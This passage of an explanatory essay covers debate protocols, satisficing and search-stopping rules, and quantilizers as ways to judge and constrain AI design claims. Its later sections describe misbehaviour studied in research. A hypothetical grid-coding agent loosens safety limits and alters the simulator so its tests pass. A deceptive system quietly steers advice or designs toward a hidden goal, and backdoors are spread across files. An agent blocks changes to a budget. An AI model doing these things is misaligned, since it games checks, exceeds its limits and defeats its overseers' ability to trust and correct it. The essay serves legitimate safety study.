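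Some other kinds of structure would help too. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies how a single AI system could convince a judge without an opponent. According to Li and colleagues, one of its methods works when the judgments follow a simple algebraic formula. In the simplest case, the correct answers lie on a straight line, so someone who lies about one point must either lie about nearly all the others or give answers that visibly don't fit a line. The lower bound does not apply to judgments that follow such a formula, but there is little reason to think that people's judgments of hospital plans or chip designs do.

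### Putting probabilities on the parts

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes a different approach to the same problem. The claimant (the "prover") splits the claim into parts. The challenger (the "estimator") gives a probability that each part is true, and doesn't have to identify a false one. The claimant must then pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The reward depends on the size of the error. If neither debater can locate a flaw, the challenger wins.

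Suppose the claimant says that none of 1,000 options is better, but one is, and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives each option a 0.1% chance of being better. Whichever option the claimant picks is almost certainly not better, so the estimator is wrong by only 0.1 percentage points and the claimant earns almost nothing. The claimant can therefore no longer win with an obfuscated argument.

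But the estimator can give the same answer when the claim is true. Each probability is still off by only 0.1 percentage points, but the overall verdict is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule this out by requiring the argument to be stable, meaning that small errors in its parts can't have a large effect on the whole. A true claim with an unstable argument loses on average. They describe this as erring on the side of safety, and argue that it is unavoidable because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones.

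Li and colleagues point out that stability and low sensitivity are equivalent, so the two protocols can handle the same claims. The older protocol has weaker guarantees, since it rewards correct answers on average over many questions and the estimator's best strategy depends on the claimant. The bound on the estimator's work also grows by a factor of about eight with each extra part, so nobody could use the older protocol on 1,000 parts at once.

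For an optimality claim over a long list, with no bound and one better option at most, the verdicts would be:

| Rule | If a hidden option is better | If nothing is better |
|---|---|---|
| An unrefuted argument is correct | Claimant usually wins | Claimant wins |
| Sensitivity-based debate | Challenger wins by objecting | Challenger wins by objecting |
| Prover-estimator debate | Estimator wins on average | Estimator wins on average |

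No row in the table separates the two columns reliably. The newer protocols lead judges to reject true claims, whereas the old default leads them to accept false ones. Buhl and colleagues describe an unstable question in prover-estimator debate as one that gets no answer, and that is the right way to read a claimant's defeat. It means that nobody has established that the option is the best, and it isn't evidence that a better one exists.

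### "We cannot know whether this is the best"

A debater could also say that the question has no answer yet. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. If admitting ignorance were enough, a debater could win every debate by saying that nobody knows.

In one example, a debater justifies the claim that a question can't be settled by putting it to a kind of test. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, have 100 moves to settle who wins a board game. Alice says that the game will go on too long to settle. The two then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob wins within 100 moves, the question could be settled, and if he doesn't, Alice has justified her claim.

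If Alice claims that we cannot know whether her option is the best, Bob can refute her by producing a better option or by proving that none exists. A judge can often check either one easily. Alice can support her claim by showing that there are many options, that the best known bound is far from the value of her option, and that the challenger found only one in 20 of the planted improvements.

If Bob is weak, Alice's reply will stand too often, just as a false optimality claim would, but the consequences are milder. The user hears of a doubt that a stronger opponent could have removed, and will probably spend some extra money searching.

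Overuse of "we cannot know" is a bigger problem, because it is true of most designs outside mathematics, and a debater who could win by saying it would have no reason to design anything. Irving and colleagues warn that developers would notice if debaters admitted ignorance so often that debate became useless. They might not notice the opposite failure, when a debater should have admitted ignorance but the opponent couldn't show it. For design questions, it would make sense to accept an admission of ignorance only from a debater who also proposes an option, and to judge that option on its merits.

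The debaters could also state how likely it is that something better exists, but a judge who simply picks a winner would reward overconfidence. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a statement with a 98% chance of being true. A debater who says 99.99% will look better than one who says 98% in 98% of cases. They therefore scored debaters with a rule under which honest probabilities do best on average. One such rule scores each debater by the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. The honest debater then averages −0.098 and the overconfident one −0.184, because the overconfident debater scores so badly in the 2% of cases where the statement is false.

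Debaters' confidence can be scored only once the truth is known, and for optimality claims it may never be known. Developers could score debaters on planted cases, where the developers know that a better option exists, and on cases with a proven best option. They would then have to hope that debaters who are honest about their confidence on those cases are also honest on the rest.

### Who has to produce the alternative

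Irving and colleagues call legal argument a useful analogy for debate, because experts on each side explain technical matters to a judge or jury with no background in them. Courts also have long experience with claims about untried alternatives, and US law has two opposite defaults for such claims.

In many US states, a person who claims a product's design was defective has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, adopted this rule in its 1998 restatement of product liability law. A qualified expert's testimony that the manufacturer could practically have used the alternative may be enough, and the injured person doesn't have to build it.

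The main argument for this rule is that every product has some danger that looks avoidable after an accident. A jury that sees only the injury may blame the manufacturer for a risk that no design could have removed. If the jury is shown a specific alternative, it can compare the product with it. The manufacturer can't be expected to prove that no safer design is possible.

The main argument against requiring the injured person to propose a better design is that the manufacturer has the engineers and the test results, while the injured person has to pay an expert to come up with one. If that costs more than the case is worth, a bad design goes unchallenged. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the Supreme Court of California let the injured person show only that the design caused the injury, after which the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

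The opposite default applies when a US law restricts certain basic rights, such as freedom of speech. Under the least-restrictive-means test, the government must show that less restrictive alternatives would not achieve its purpose. In *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), the government defended a law that made it a crime for website owners to expose children to sexual material. The challengers suggested that parents could use filtering software instead. The Supreme Court held that the government had to prove that filtering software would be less effective than the law, and probably hadn't done so.

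This makes sense when the government chose the measure, knows why it rejected the others, and would be taking away something valuable if it were wrong. Taken literally, though, the test requires proof that nothing better exists. Justice Harry Blackmun complained in 1979 that any judge with some imagination could think of something slightly less restrictive in almost any case. Some courts have therefore limited what the government must prove. In *United States v. Wilgus* (2011), a federal appeals court said that the government must defend its own choice and refute the alternatives that the challenger proposes, but not every conceivable one.

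The product liability rule suits debates in which the challenger is strong and a second-best option does little harm. If tests show that the challenger finds 90% of planted improvements, it is reasonable to go ahead with a chip design that the challenger couldn't beat. A judge who initially saw a 50% chance that a better design exists would then put that chance at about 9%. The challenger should still be able to win by proving that a better design exists, even if it can't name one.

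The least-restrictive-means test suits cases where a claimant uses "there is no alternative" to justify something harmful or irreversible. Suppose an AI system recommends closing a hospital on the grounds that no other plan would balance the budget. The people who depend on the hospital shouldn't lose it because a challenger who detects only 5% of better plans found none. The claimant should have to list the alternatives it considered and show why each one fails.

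*Wilgus* suggests how to keep that burden manageable. The challenger can add plans to the list, and the claimant must answer those too, but not plans that neither side has named. If the claimant succeeds, the judge can conclude that closing the hospital is better than every plan on the list. Whether the judge can also conclude that it is better than every possible plan depends on how good the search for alternatives was.

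## Asking for a good enough option instead of the best

People who ask for a plan may not need the best one. It may never be possible to show that closing a hospital is better than every other plan, but they could ask for any plan that balances the budget and keeps an emergency department within 30 minutes of every home. A judge can check a proposed plan against those two requirements without knowing the alternatives. Economists use the term "satisficing" for accepting an option that meets a set standard instead of looking for the best.

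### Simon's house seller

The idea comes from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon. Economic theory at the time assumed that people know every option, attach a value to every outcome and pick the highest. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon saw no evidence that people can do this when a choice is at all complicated, and described a simpler way of choosing.

A man selling his house decides that $15,000 is an acceptable price. Offers arrive one at a time, and he takes the first that reaches that price. This rule accepts both $16,000 and $25,000, although anyone would rather have $25,000. Simon replied to this objection that the seller may never have both offers at once, and has to answer one before he sees the next. Money above a certain amount may also matter much less to him.

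Simon's other example is a chess player who looks for a "good" move instead of the "best" one. He estimated that there are about 10²⁴ ways to play the next eight moves by each side from a middle-game position. By looking only for a line that led to a clearly won position, he analyzed two such positions with fewer than 100 lines each. But in chess, as in Go, a winning move is always a best move, so the example makes the method look better than it is.

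The 1955 paper has no name for this way of choosing. According to *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), Simon introduced the word "satisficing" in a 1956 article about a very simple organism that survives by choosing this way. He later thought "best so far" described the idea better than "good enough".

### A claim about one option

The claim that x is good enough is a threshold claim:

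value(x) ≥ t

Here t is the required level. Unlike an optimality claim, which begins with "for every y in the option set", a claim that an option is good enough doesn't involve any other option y. If the claimant says that a bridge will carry 40-tonne lorries, the challenger can win by finding a joint that fails at 35 tonnes, without designing another bridge. In the 2026 experiments with weaker judges, critics were useful for this kind of work, where they had to find a fault in something the judge could already see.

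A false claim that a design is good enough is also easier to expose with a spot check than a false claim that it is the best. If a bridge has to meet four requirements and doesn't, checking one at random has at least a one in four chance of finding a failure, however many other bridges are possible.

Simon noticed the same difference in linear programming. In the workshop that makes two products, the plan x = 2 and y = 2 earns 10. If the owner asked for at least 10, a judge can confirm by arithmetic that the plan passes and doesn't need the weights that prove an upper bound. Once a plan meets the requirement, Simon wrote, "it is not necessary to determine whether there exists an alternative plan" that earns more.

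Thresholds can also avoid arguments about how to weigh several criteria. Simon suggested setting a separate level for each criterion, such as a job's salary, climate or prestige. A developer could ask for a language model with a loss below 2.4 and fewer than 400 million parameters, without deciding how many parameters a small reduction in loss is worth. But a model with an excellent loss would fail if it had 401 million parameters.

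All of this requires a judge who can measure value. Wentworth couldn't say how good a refrigerator was for him, and a threshold wouldn't have helped. In one respect thresholds are harder to apply than comparisons, because the judge has to know how good an option is, not only which of two is better. When Landesberg tested GPT-5, it was much worse at rating chatbot answers separately than at comparing them. If a quality is hard to put a number on, an example may be a better way to set the threshold. "At least as safe as the bridge the town has used for 40 years" is still a comparative claim, but the comparison is always with the same bridge, which everybody knows well.

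Finding an option that passes can still be hard. Suppose values are whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000, and someone can always say whether any option reaches a given level. Starting at 500,000 and halving the remaining range with each question would reveal the best possible value in about 20 questions. So satisficing saves the claimant work only when the level is well below the best. A claimant who reports that no option reaches the level is again making a claim about every option, which raises the same difficulties as claiming that one option is the best.

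### "Within 5% of the best"

It is tempting to treat "nearly the best" as a kind of "good enough". Logically, it belongs with the optimality claims:

for every y in the option set, value(x) ≥ 0.95 × value(y)

Suppose x is worth 80. The claim that x is worth at least 75 is true regardless of the other options. But the claim that x is within 5% of the best depends on them, so the judge needs proof that no option is worth more than 84.2.

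The looser claim, that x is within 5% of the best, is easier to prove, but it can be harder to refute when it is false. If x is worth 80, an option worth 81 is enough to refute the claim that x is the best. Refuting the looser claim requires an option worth more than 84.2, and such options are rarer.

Sometimes loosening the claim doesn't help anyone. Suppose a salesman has to visit 100 towns. Some pairs of towns are joined by a direct road of length 1, and travel between any other pair counts as 1,000. The claimant has a tour with 99 legs on direct roads and one leg between towns with no direct road, for a total length of 1,099, and claims only that it is at most ten times as long as the shortest tour.

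- If some tour uses direct roads only, its length is 100. Ten times that is 1,000, so the claim is false.
- If there is no such tour, every tour uses at least one missing road and is at least 1,099 long. The claim is true, and the claimant's tour is in fact the shortest.

To settle either the loose claim or the claim that the tour is the shortest, the judge has to find out whether a tour on direct roads exists. That question is among the hardest in NP, even for someone who already has a tour with only one missing road. Raising the length of a missing road to a million makes the claim "at most 1,000 times as long" equally hard to settle. Sartaj Sahni and Teofilo Gonzalez used this kind of construction in 1976 to prove that, for any fixed multiple, no fast method can always find a tour within that multiple of the shortest unless P = NP.

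The result depends on distances that no map could have. For towns on a flat map with straight-line distances, computer scientists have known since the 1990s how to find a tour within any fixed percentage of the shortest length fairly quickly. A judge can't assume either case without knowing something about the problem. But on any map, a judge can check whether a tour is no longer than 1,100 by adding up its 100 distances.

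### Setting the level

The level could come from what the option is for. If the heaviest lorry in the region weighs 40 tonnes, a bridge has to carry 40 tonnes plus a margin, and engineers can fix that number before anyone proposes a design. A requirement like this doesn't depend on how hard it is to meet, so if no design meets it, the town should do without a bridge.

Another possibility is to compare the plan or design with the best known option. For example, a new recipe for the NanoGPT speedrun has to beat the current record. This keeps people from accepting something worse than what they already have, but the standard is low when every known option is poor, so it should be combined with a minimum requirement.

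Simon thought people adjust the level they will accept as they search, raising it when acceptable options are easy to find and lowering it when they are not. Artinger and colleagues describe a study of online used-car dealers, almost all of whom started with a high price and cut it at fixed intervals until the car sold. The intervals were shorter where more dealers competed. This makes sense when the market determines how hard the search is. But if an AI system does the search and learns that the level drops whenever it reports failure, it has a reason to fail. Developers could lower the level only after a separate search, preferably by a different model, had also failed.

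The standard complaint about satisficing is that the level is arbitrary. Why should 80 be enough, and not 79 or 85? Some levels have a reason behind them, as with the 40-tonne bridge, but others don't, and Simon said only that his method works if people can set the level "reasonably". Still, a challenger can dispute a level that somebody has chosen openly, and doesn't need a new design to do it. If the chosen level is 80, one good argument against it is that the last three designs all scored above 90.

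### When another search isn't worth its cost

Where each new option takes money or time to produce, the level can come from a calculation. Martin Weitzman published the general solution in 1979 as a problem about Pandora, who has a row of closed boxes and pays to open each one. *A more general Pandora’s rule?* (2015) gives the formula. The level is the lowest y at which the cost of one more option is at least the expected gain from it:

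cost ≥ average of max(0, value of the new option − y)

Suppose the value of a new design is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. If the claimant already has a design worth y, the new one is better with probability (100 − y)/100, and when it is better, it is better by (100 − y)/2 on average. The expected gain is the product:

(100 − y)² / 200

If a new design costs 2, in the same units as value, the search should stop at the level y where (100 − y)² = 400, which is y = 80. At that level, a new design has a one in five chance of being better, and the average improvement when it is better is 10, so the expected gain is 2, equal to the cost. If a new design costs 0.5, then (100 − y)² = 100 and the level is 90, so halving the distance from the maximum requires cutting the cost to a quarter.

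| Cost per design | Level | Designs tried, on average | Average value accepted | Value minus search costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 2.5 | 80 | 75 |
| 2 | 80 | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| 2 | 99 | 100 | 99.5 | −100.5 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 95 | 90 |

Holding out for a score of 99 loses far more than settling for 60, which loses only a little. Reaching 99 takes 100 designs on average and gains 9.5 points over holding out for 80.

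When the options differ in kind, each has its own level, and the rule is to try the one with the highest level first. Suppose one approach costs 1 to try and gives a value between 60 and 80. Another also costs 1 and gives 100 one time in ten and nothing otherwise. The long shot has a level of 90, since a one in ten chance of gaining 10 more is worth 1, which is the cost of trying it. The safe approach has a level of about 74. So the long shot should go first, even though its average value is 10 and the safe approach's is 70. The safe approach is still available if the long shot fails, and there is no need to try it if the long shot works.

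A deadline makes the lowest price worth accepting fall over time. In an appendix, Simon calculated the house seller's best minimum price for each day by working backwards from the last day. Suppose one offer comes each day, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the seller must accept the last one if he has refused the others. With one more offer to come, he should refuse anything below 50, the average he can expect tomorrow. With two more to come, the minimum is 62.5, and with three it is about 69.5.

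The weak point is having to know the distribution of values. Simon remarked that the seller needs "virtually complete information" about future offers, and that real sellers don't have it. *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025) reworks Weitzman's problem for someone who can't put clear probabilities on unfamiliar options, as people designing something new usually can't. A NanoGPT contestant who had estimated the gain from further search during the plateau of early 2025 would probably have stopped long before the record fell to 6.7 seconds.

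A claimant who says "more search isn't worth it" is making a claim about options nobody has seen. A challenger can contest it with evidence about how much recent searches have gained, or by pointing to one promising direction that the claimant's estimate left out.

### Is this only maximising with the costs counted?

Economists have often replied to Simon that a person who stops at 80 because the next design costs too much is still maximising, once the cost of the search is counted. This is correct for the calculations above. Artinger and colleagues agree that when the distribution is known, the best search rule is very often to set a level and stop at the first option that reaches it. In one famous puzzle, an employer sees candidates in random order, can't call anyone back, and wants the single best. The best strategy is to let the first 37% go and then take the first candidate who is better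 than all of them.

They think it is different when nobody can list the possible outcomes, or when there are too many options for any computer to check. Nobody can then work out an optimal stopping point, so the way to judge a stopping rule is to test it against other rules. Simple rules often do well in such tests. Simon's answer was that people generally don't know the cost of finding another option, so they can't subtract it. They could pay for research into those costs, but they would first have to decide how much research to pay for, which is the same problem again.

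The dispute matters less to a judge in a debate than it seems to, because "This design scores at least 80" is not an optimality claim, whatever the reason for choosing 80. "I have searched exactly as much as it was worth searching" is an optimality claim about ways of searching, and it is probably harder to check than the original claim about designs.

### Who chooses among the options that pass

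If 100 bridge designs meet the town's requirements, the requirements don't determine which one the town gets. An AI system choosing for the town could pick the one that only a certain supplier can build, without saying anything false about it. A strict demand for the best design would leave the system much less choice, if anyone could enforce it.

In *Unexploitable search*, Pfau and Irving (2025) call this the exploitable search problem. Their main example is research advice. A deceptive AI system could give scientists only sound suggestions while consistently leaving out things the scientists had overlooked. Pfau and Irving are concerned with tasks where one bad answer does little harm but many answers serving the same hidden purpose could do a lot.

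If the system picked at random among the good answers, it couldn't serve a hidden purpose. Simply rewarding randomness doesn't achieve this, because a model can vary the names of the variables in its code and keep the security hole. Pfau and Irving propose a game instead:

1. Bob secretly chooses a rule that labels some outputs "evil".
2. Alice, who can't see the rule, produces an output.
3. If the rule doesn't label it evil, Alice wins.
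4. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce an output that scores about as well and isn't labelled evil.

Bob's rule doesn't have to relate to real harm. Suppose four designs score equally well. Bob does best with a rule that spares only one of them, which he can then produce himself. If Alice has a favourite, Bob will spare a different one. Her only protection is to choose each design a quarter of the time, so a model that secretly wants a particular design gets it only a quarter of the time.

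This doesn't make the output safe, since half the designs that pass might be harmful. Pfau and Irving assume that every bad output has a good one nearby that scores about as well, such as the same program with the security hole removed. If so, at least half of a random chooser's outputs are good, which they offer as a "weak goal" to start from.

Several problems remain unsolved. The argument assumes players with unlimited computing power, and choosing evenly among all good programs is probably infeasible for real players. Pfau and Irving suggest limiting Bob to rules that a short prompt can express, so that training doesn't waste effort on variable names, but those rules would miss any danger that no short prompt describes. Bob might also share Alice's hidden goal and go easy on her. Pfau and Irving reported no experiments. The test they would find convincing is to teach a model to write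 insecure code, train it on the game, and see whether its rate of security holes returns to normal.

A commenter on the proposal raised a more basic problem. If Bob has a rule that detects harm, he can also reverse it and label the harmless outputs evil. An Alice who would otherwise have behaved well then learns, by playing against both versions, to do harm about half the time. The reply was that rules about real harm would be a small part of everything Bob could choose from, and that for low-stakes work it is enough if Alice can't keep serving one purpose across many tasks. The reply included a concession that for high-stakes work the necessary assumption is very strong and probably false for things like backdoors in code. So the game can't replace strict requirements on a bridge, where a single bad choice could kill people.

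The same commenter would rather keep the AI system close to what a careful person would do next. The reply was that this approach needs a steady supply of human work to imitate and holds the system back once it is more capable than people.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had proposed a simple way to stay close to human choices in a 2016 paper. Her procedure, the quantilizer, works like this:

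1. Start from a distribution of options that people trust, such as the bridge designs that qualified engineers would propose, each with the probability that they would propose it.
2. Rank the designs by the measure of value.
3. Pick one at random from the top fraction q, keeping the proportions of the original distribution.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents this as a precise version of satisficing. It also limits the expected harm that the measure of value leaves out. The procedure scales the top fraction's total probability from q up to 1, so no design becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. Expected harm therefore can't exceed 1/q times that distribution's expected harm, even for kinds of harm that nobody has thought of.

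Suppose one in every 10,000 designs by engineers has a hidden flaw that will cause a collapse costing $50 million. Picking one of these designs at random has an expected harm of $5,000. Picking at random from the top 10% (q = 10%) has an expected harm of at most $50,000, even if every flawed design is in that top 10%. With q = 1%, the expected harm is at most $500,000. If the flaw is what makes a design score so well, a system that always takes the top-ranked design will choose a flawed one every time, and the expected harm is the full $50 million.

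If the designs' values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the average design is worth 50, the average of the top tenth is 95, and the average of the top hundredth is 99.5. Choosing from the top tenth therefore adds 45 points on average, while narrowing the choice to the top hundredth adds only 4.5 more and allows ten times the harm.

Developers often generate ten answers and keep the best, which is similar to quantilizing. This also makes each option at most ten times as likely as it would be in a single draw, but the average value is only about 91 for the same spread of values. MIRI reports Taylor's proof that no procedure with this limit on harm has a higher expected value than quantilizing.

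Random choice also leaves the AI system no free choice to exploit, provided that a program the developers trust does the ranking and drawing.

The guarantee depends on the trusted distribution. If engineers often make dangerous proposals, a limit of ten times their harm still allows a lot of harm. Taylor also showed that quantilizers do badly when ordinary options tend to be either very good or very bad, and when they choose repeatedly. Suppose a backdoor needs an unusual choice in each of six files, and programmers make each of those choices one time in ten. They would produce the whole backdoor by accident once in a million programs. A quantilizer with q = 10% that handles each file separately could produce it every time, because the factor of ten applies six times. Choosing among whole programs keeps the factor at ten, but requires a trusted distribution of whole programs.

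Carey (2019) found in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that the guarantee requires a limit on how much an option's true value can exceed its score. Without that limit, imitating people gives the best guarantee.

Carey also tried quantilizers in three simulated tasks with a flawed score. In a pinball game, for instance, a program could collect points forever by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. In all three tasks, programs trained to maximise the score got high scores but did badly at the real task, and the quantilizers did better at it. A quantilizer with q = 1% also clearly beat plain imitation of human players at making a one-legged robot hop. But quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, which theory had predicted would suit them best.

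### Giving an AI system a level as its goal

A threshold is harmless in itself when a judge uses it to check a finished design, but it may not be when an AI agent tries to reach it. Suppose an agent has to save the town at least $1 million, and it maximises the probability of doing so rather than the amount saved. It is still a maximiser, so even when it is 99% sure of success, it can go to extremes to become 99.9% sure, such as preventing anyone from changing the budget. MIRI mentions a related objection, that an agent that only tries to reach a threshold may build a maximiser to do it. A quantilizer probably wouldn't, as long as the people it imitates would almost never build one.

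Recent theory supports holding back from full optimisation. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study agents that maximise a fixed score for outcomes, when the score only approximates what people want. In one example, a coding agent for an electricity grid is rewarded for reducing outages and for passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. They prove that, under certain conditions, a very capable agent avoids catastrophe only if the score contains an impractically large amount of information about people's preferences. Under the same conditions, acting at random is safe, because causing a catastrophe takes competence.

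They also prove that an agent can do better than this harmless baseline if it optimises less. Their agent maximises:

λ × (expected score) − (distance from the baseline)

The distance measures how far the agent's choices have moved from the baseline's, and λ sets how hard the agent optimises. An option that scores one point higher becomes e^λ times as likely relative to the baseline, or about 7.4 times with λ = 2. With any information about people's preferences, however little, some combination of score and λ beats the baseline. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law.

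The proof doesn't give a way to find the right λ. The result about catastrophe also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of others, or at least of outcomes in other groups, so it probably overstates how hard preferences are to convey. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises a similar concern about quantilizers. Making the selection stricter seems to improve performance, so people will keep doing it until something fails, perhaps without warning. A quantilizer that builds a successor also has no particular reason to make it a quantilizer.

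### Losing to someone who doesn't settle

A developer who settles for a product that scores 80 may lose every customer to a rival who keeps searching for one that scores 99. The rival spends 200 on search instead of 10, but the extra spending is worthwhile if the whole market is worth 1,000 and goes to the better product.

One reply is that 80 was the wrong level. In a race, a design's value depends on what rivals offer, but the calculation valued a design at 90 regardless. A developer can include the effect of competition in the measure of value and recalculate. This keeps the method usable, but the rival can do the same, and then each has a reason to go above the other's level. The extra search may leave less time for checking. A safety requirement can hold under this pressure only if it binds both developers, for example because a regulator sets it.

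Quantilizers have the same problem. To pick from the top 0.1% of a distribution, a developer has to generate and score about 1,000 options for every one that is good enough to use. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that this is a lot of work for what it gains over using the underlying model directly, and doubts that quantilizers could compete even if they were safer.

The pressure is weakest where extra value brings no reward. If no lorry in the region weighs more than 40 tonnes, the town has little use for a bridge that can carry 90 tonnes, and a builder who offers one at a higher price will probably lose the contract.
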